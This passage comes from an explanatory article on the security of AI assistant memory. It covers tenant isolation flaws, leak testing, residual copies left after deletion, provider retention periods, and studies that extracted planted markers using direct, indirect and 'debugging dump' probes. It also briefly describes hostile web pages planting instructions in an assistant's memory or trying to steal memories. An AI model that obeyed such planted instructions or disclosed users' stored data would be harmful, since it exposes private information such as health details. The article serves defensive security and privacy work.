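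The strongest way to keep Alice's records from Bob is to put them in separate databases with separate logins. An identifier from Alice's database then means nothing in Bob's, so the mistake in Chroma's lookup would be harmless. But separate databases add overhead, which led RedNote to put everyone's memories in one collection. That overhead is manageable for a service with 50 corporate customers but hardly for one with millions of individual users. Separation also gives no protection if the operator leaves the databases open to the internet or uses one administrator's key for all of them.

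A *namespace* is a labeled compartment within a shared database, such as a tenant in Chroma. Namespaces cost much less than a separate database for each customer, but they keep customers' data apart only if the software checks the label on every request, which Chroma's didn't. An operator shouldn't rely on namespaces alone if one customer seeing another's data would cause serious harm.

#### Row-level rules

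Row-level rules also work within a shared database, but they don't depend on programmers remembering to filter every query by owner. This makes them the best choice for a service with many small users, provided its database supports them. They may not protect memories if the application connects through an administrator's account, which can often bypass them.

The rules also depend on reliably identifying who is asking. *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a common format for memory requests in which each request names the agent it is for. If the service accepted that name without checking it, Bob could give the name of Alice's agent and read her memories. MemClaw instead discards any agent name the sender supplies and looks up the agent that belongs to the key.

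The label stored with each memory must also match the access rule. Munirathinam notes that Mem0 labels records by user, while Letta, another memory system, labels its archive by agent, which doesn't separate two people who share that agent.

#### A key for each tenant

An operator can also encrypt each tenant's records with a different key, so that if a faulty check gives Bob Alice's record, he can't read it without her key. Cyborg, which sells such encryption, uses the Chroma flaws to argue for this approach in *Tenant Isolation Keeps Breaking in Vector Databases*.

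Whether encrypting each tenant's collection with a separate key protects it from other tenants depends on how the server picks the key. Suppose Bob requests Alice's collection by its identifier. If the server uses the key of the collection's owner, it decrypts Alice's text and returns it to Bob. If it uses the key of the logged-in user, decryption fails and Bob gets nothing useful. Chroma has offered customer-managed encryption keys since December 2025, according to its *Changelog*, but a customer would need to know which design applies before relying on those keys for protection against other tenants.

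A customer who controls her encryption key can also withdraw it if she learns of a breach, and the server can then no longer decrypt her records. This doesn't recover anything an intruder has already copied, and her assistant can't read its memories until she restores the key.

#### Tests that try to break in

Each of these controls can fail without anyone noticing, because the service keeps working normally for honest users. The only way to detect a failure is to attempt access that should be blocked. For example, a developer can create two test customers, store a record containing a unique phrase for one of them, and try to retrieve it with the other's login. If any reply contains the phrase, the record has leaked.

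The test has to cover every route. HiddenLayer lists six operations on Chroma's collections, such as reading, searching and deleting, and each is available in two versions of the interface, so there are 12 combinations to test for each type of account. The developer should repeat them without a login and with an account that has lost its permission, and check that the rightful owner can still get the record.

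A single direct read usually reveals a missing ownership check, because a program that lacks the check normally lacks it on every read. Repeating the same read therefore adds little, even though MemClaw's result of 0 leaks in 36 attempts is statistically compatible with a leak rate of up to 9.6%. Search needs more testing because its results depend on how the records rank. A forbidden record may appear for one question and not for another, so the developer has to try many questions, including some that closely match the record.

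These tests are easy enough to run before every release. Chroma's lookup has ignored the tenant since version 0.4.17, and a test in which one customer used another customer's identifier would have revealed it.

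## Memories that remain after deletion

An intruder in a memory store can read everything still there, including records users think they have deleted. Suppose the user with the cardiology appointment deletes, in June, the conversation in which she mentioned it. By then the software may have copied the appointment details several times, and deleting the conversation removes only some of the copies.

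### The copies of one appointment

| Copy | Does deleting the conversation remove it? | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat log | Yes, after a delay | Deleting the conversation |
| Extracted fact | Often not | Deleting the memory itself |
| Summary of several chats | Only if the software updates the summary | Rewriting it without the deleted chat |
| Embedding | Only if the database erases it too | Erasing the numbers, not just marking them as deleted |
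| Cached prompt or answer | Not at once | Expiry of the cache |
| Backup | Not at once | Expiry of the backup |

Summaries are the hardest of these to clean. Someone can find and delete a separate record such as "Cardiology appointment on 12 May at 9:30", but a summary might merge it with other conversations into a remark that the user has worried about her heart since spring. To remove that remark, the software has to regenerate the summary from the remaining conversations. An attacker may also be able to reconstruct deleted text from a leftover embedding.

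If the user deletes only the memory, the conversation stays. On paid plans, Claude can still find it by searching past chats. In ChatGPT, the fact may return to memory. OpenAI says that turning memory off leaves past chats in place, and that ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns memory back on. To remove the appointment, she has to delete the saved memory, the chat where she first mentioned it, and any mention in the memory summary, other chats, saved files and connected apps. If she uploaded the clinic's letter, ChatGPT may have saved it as a separate file, which remains after she deletes the chat.

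Users can easily mistake ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option for deletion, but it only makes ChatGPT refer to the information less often and leaves the source in place. A user who chose it for a cardiologist appointment might conclude that the appointment had been deleted, when an intruder could still read about it in the chat history.

### How long the providers keep deleted data

The periods below come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and the companies' help pages on memory.

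| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted chat | Off the servers within 30 days | Off the servers within 30 days | Follows Google's general deletion policy |
| Memory made from that chat | Saved memory stays until the user deletes it | Topic stays until the user deletes it | Gemini stops using the chat to personalize answers, but saved instructions stay |
| Temporary or incognito chat | Up to 30 days | At least 30 days on Team and Enterprise plans | 72 hours |
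| Copies with longer periods | Chats already separated from the account; legal and security exceptions | Up to 5 years for de-identified training data, 5 years for feedback, up to 2 years for flagged chats | Up to 3 years for chats that people have reviewed |

OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days, and its backups may hold a deleted file for up to 30 more days. These periods are reasonable for recovering from mistakes, but a breach in that time could expose the data.

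Claude's old daily summary handled deletion better in one respect, because the software removed a deleted conversation's content from it within 24 hours. The new design, reported in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (25 August 2026), keeps a topic when the user deletes the conversation it came from, so the user has to remember to delete both.

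Under Anthropic's current rules, switching memory off for an organization leaves its members' memories in place, and members can't view or delete their own while memory is off. In August, Anthropic said that switching it off immediately deleted every member's memories. An administrator who knows only the old rule could switch memory off after a security scare and wrongly believe that the memories were gone.

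Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before sending it to outside reviewers. This helps protect the user's privacy, but it also means that deleting her activity doesn't delete the reviewers' copy. That copy may still identify her if she named herself or her doctor in the chat.

#### What the law adds

Courts can prevent deletion. *The Illusion of Privacy*, by the law firm WSHB, describes an order in the New York Times copyright case that required OpenAI to preserve chat logs, including those users had deleted.

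Privacy law generally favors deletion. Loomba and Leong argue that stored memories may count as an ordinary database of personal information, which would require companies to give access, correct errors, delete data, limit retention and keep the data secure. They add that California's privacy law, the CCPA, treats inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information. A company that deleted a conversation but kept a note that the user probably has a heart condition might therefore have met only part of her deletion request.

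### Planting a marker and deleting it

In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured how much deleted information an agent can still return. They took 500 chat histories from LongMemEval, a test of assistants' long-term memory, and planted three random "private session tokens", such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829, in each. About 5.6 billion strings were possible, so an agent that returned the right one had almost certainly found it in memory.

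The researchers tried to extract the markers in three ways. The direct probe asked for the token, the indirect probe asked what the agent remembered about the user, and the adversarial probe posed as a developer who needed a debugging dump. They counted a marker as extracted if at least one probe returned it word for word:

$$\text{extraction rate} = \frac{\text{markers returned verbatim}}{\text{markers planted}}$$

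They also measured *recall*, the share of ordinary questions about the user that the agent answered correctly. The table gives averages over searches that returned one, three or six records.

| What the agent stored | Gemma 3 12B: recall | Gemma 3 12B: extraction | GPT-4o-mini: recall | GPT-4o-mini: extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 57% | 73% | 59% | 70% |
| Key facts | 52% | 29% | 54% | 28% |
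| One-sentence summaries | 50% | 27% | 52% | 2% |

Storing key facts cut extraction by about 60% and lowered recall by about five points. The drop in extraction overstates the protection, because the markers were random strings, which summaries tend to leave out. When the researchers scored individual facts, Gemma recalled 44% of those that can be reworded with original messages and 43% with summaries. Storing key facts therefore protects a password that someone pasted into a chat much better than it protects a diagnosis.

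With original messages, retrieving more records helped both the user and the attacker. When the number of records retrieved (*k*) rose from 1 to 6, Gemma's recall rose from 46% to 66% and extraction rose from 47% to 90%. With key facts, *k* made no difference to extraction in these histories, but in a second collection with 19 to 32 sessions per history, extraction rose from 20% to 34% as *k* increased.

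The direct probe, which asked plainly, worked best. In a comparison on 100 histories with original messages, it extracted 66% of the markers from GPT-4o-mini, while the indirect probe extracted 49%. The adversarial probe extracted none because the model refused it, so an operator who tested only with obvious attacks would have judged this agent safe.

#### After the deletion

The researchers then compared ways of deleting the markers, using 50 histories, and repeated the probes. The table gives the extraction rates.

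| What the deletion changed | Messages, Gemma | Messages, GPT-4o-mini | Key facts, Gemma | Key facts, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79% | 70% | 21% | 20% |
| Original text only | 0% | 0% | 21% | 22% |
| Original text, with the summary rewritten from it | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Every copy, by removing the marker | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Every copy, by putting "[REDACTED]" in its place | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

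When the agent stored key facts, deleting the original text had no measurable effect. The 21% is low only because most markers never got into the key facts. Those that did stayed there, so the figure is not the chance that a deleted fact survives. A summary is meant to keep facts like the cardiology appointment, so the appointment would very probably remain if the operator deleted only the original text.

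The zeros are less reassuring than they look because the researchers knew the exact string to remove, and a model can't return a random string that no longer appears anywhere in its memory. Deleting a user's heart condition is harder, because the software also has to find indirect references such as "her specialist" and "the Tuesday visit". Redaction could leave a record saying that she sees "[REDACTED]" at the heart clinic, which would still suggest that she has a heart condition.

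Rewriting a summary from the cleaned conversations avoids having to search the old one for every rewording of a deleted fact. However, it requires another run of the model, and the system has to track which conversations each summary came from. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their exact matching can't detect reworded facts, and they didn't test whether anything remained in embeddings or caches.

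### Deleted chats in a phone's working memory

Deletion can also fail on a device that keeps no chat log. In *Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics*, Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues used a tool they built for police investigations to recover deleted chats from ten Android apps that run a language model on the phone itself.

During a chat, such an app holds the conversation's tokens in the phone's working memory, along with a *key-value cache* of the model's saved computations for those tokens. When the user deletes the chat, the app drops its reference to this data but doesn't overwrite it.

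The researchers ran 60 sessions with three models, with the context window set to 256 or 512 tokens. After deleting each chat, they copied the app's working memory. They recovered every token still in the context window and, on average, 38% of the older tokens that had dropped out. They then loaded the recovered data into a new session with a larger window and asked the model to list the notes they had entered.

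The new sessions listed 46 notes on average, although only 27 remained in the original window. The paper reports this as recovering 169.6% of the knowledge, but the researchers had entered 94 notes on average, so the new sessions listed about half of them.

In a separate test, the recovered sessions also reproduced the original sessions' errors. Both were asked 150 questions about things nobody had told them, and both invented an answer to 26. An investigator would do better to rely on the recovered text than on the sessions' answers, although Xu and colleagues regard those answers as credible evidence.

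This method doesn't work on a hosted memory store. The investigator needs the phone while the app is still running, along with special access to its working memory, and a new conversation can overwrite the old one. To do the same with a cloud assistant, someone would need a copy of the provider's server memory, which the researchers didn't try to get. The provider's own logs would be a much easier source, and Xu and colleagues note that investigators can obtain them through legal process.

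### Storing less in the first place

A record that the software never saved can't leak through a faulty filter, a malicious tool, a stolen backup or any other route. No other control blocks so many routes, but the assistant can't use the record either, so how much less useful it becomes depends on which records the software doesn't save.

#### Expiry dates

An expiry date limits how much history a thief can copy at once. Google deletes Gemini chats after 18 months by default, and users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit. At ten chats a week, an account would hold about 780 chats under the default and 130 under the shortest setting. OpenAI keeps ordinary ChatGPT chats until the user or a workspace's retention policy deletes them.

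Expiry can also stop a delayed attack. If the café's web page planted an instruction in May and memories expired after 30 days, the instruction would be gone before the user exported her calendar in July. Expiry helps much less against a malicious tool that she uses every week, because the tool can collect new records before they expire.

How much is lost when a memory is deleted depends on the kind of fact. The cardiology appointment has little use after 12 May, but a gluten allergy matters for as long as the assistant recommends restaurants. Where a company has set its own retention period for chats, Anthropic generally applies it to Claude's memory too, and deletes entries that nobody has updated within that period. This rule suits projects, but it could delete the allergy because it never changes. A better rule would set an expiry date for each record when the assistant saves it, though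 a model might sometimes set the wrong date.

#### Refusing sensitive topics

Claude doesn't save health information by default, so a user who wants an exercise plan that takes her heart condition into account has to mention the condition again. But an attacker who reaches only the saved topics shouldn't find it there. If she turns sensitive topics on, turning the setting off later removes the sensitive items Claude has already saved.

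This is a sensible default because it has little downside and a leak about someone's health can do lasting harm. But it doesn't cover the chat history, and it works only if the model identifies sensitive information correctly.

OpenAI and Google leave more of the decision to users. OpenAI warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if users share it, and Google says Gemini may use such information from their chats to personalize answers. Both suggest temporary chats for anything users don't want the assistant to remember.

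OpenAI is stricter with healthcare customers. Its improved memory is off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare. OpenAI's agreement with these customers on handling patient data doesn't cover the feature, so the company tells them not to enter patients' health information when using it. A clinic can still let the assistant remember how staff like their reports, but it loses the benefit of having the assistant remember individual patients.

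#### Chats without memory

A temporary chat doesn't save new memories, but it may still use existing ones. To prevent this in ChatGPT, the user has to select "Unpersonalized" before starting the chat. Otherwise, a hostile web page could try to steal memories that the chat uses.

Claude lets users turn memory off for a single chat. In that chat, Claude doesn't read or save memories and can't search past chats, so a hostile page can't use it to reach either. The user loses personalized answers only in that chat, which matters little if she is looking up a café's opening hours. But the chat stays in her history, where Claude can find it from other conversations. If she mentioned her cardiologist there, she would still have to delete the chat to prevent that.
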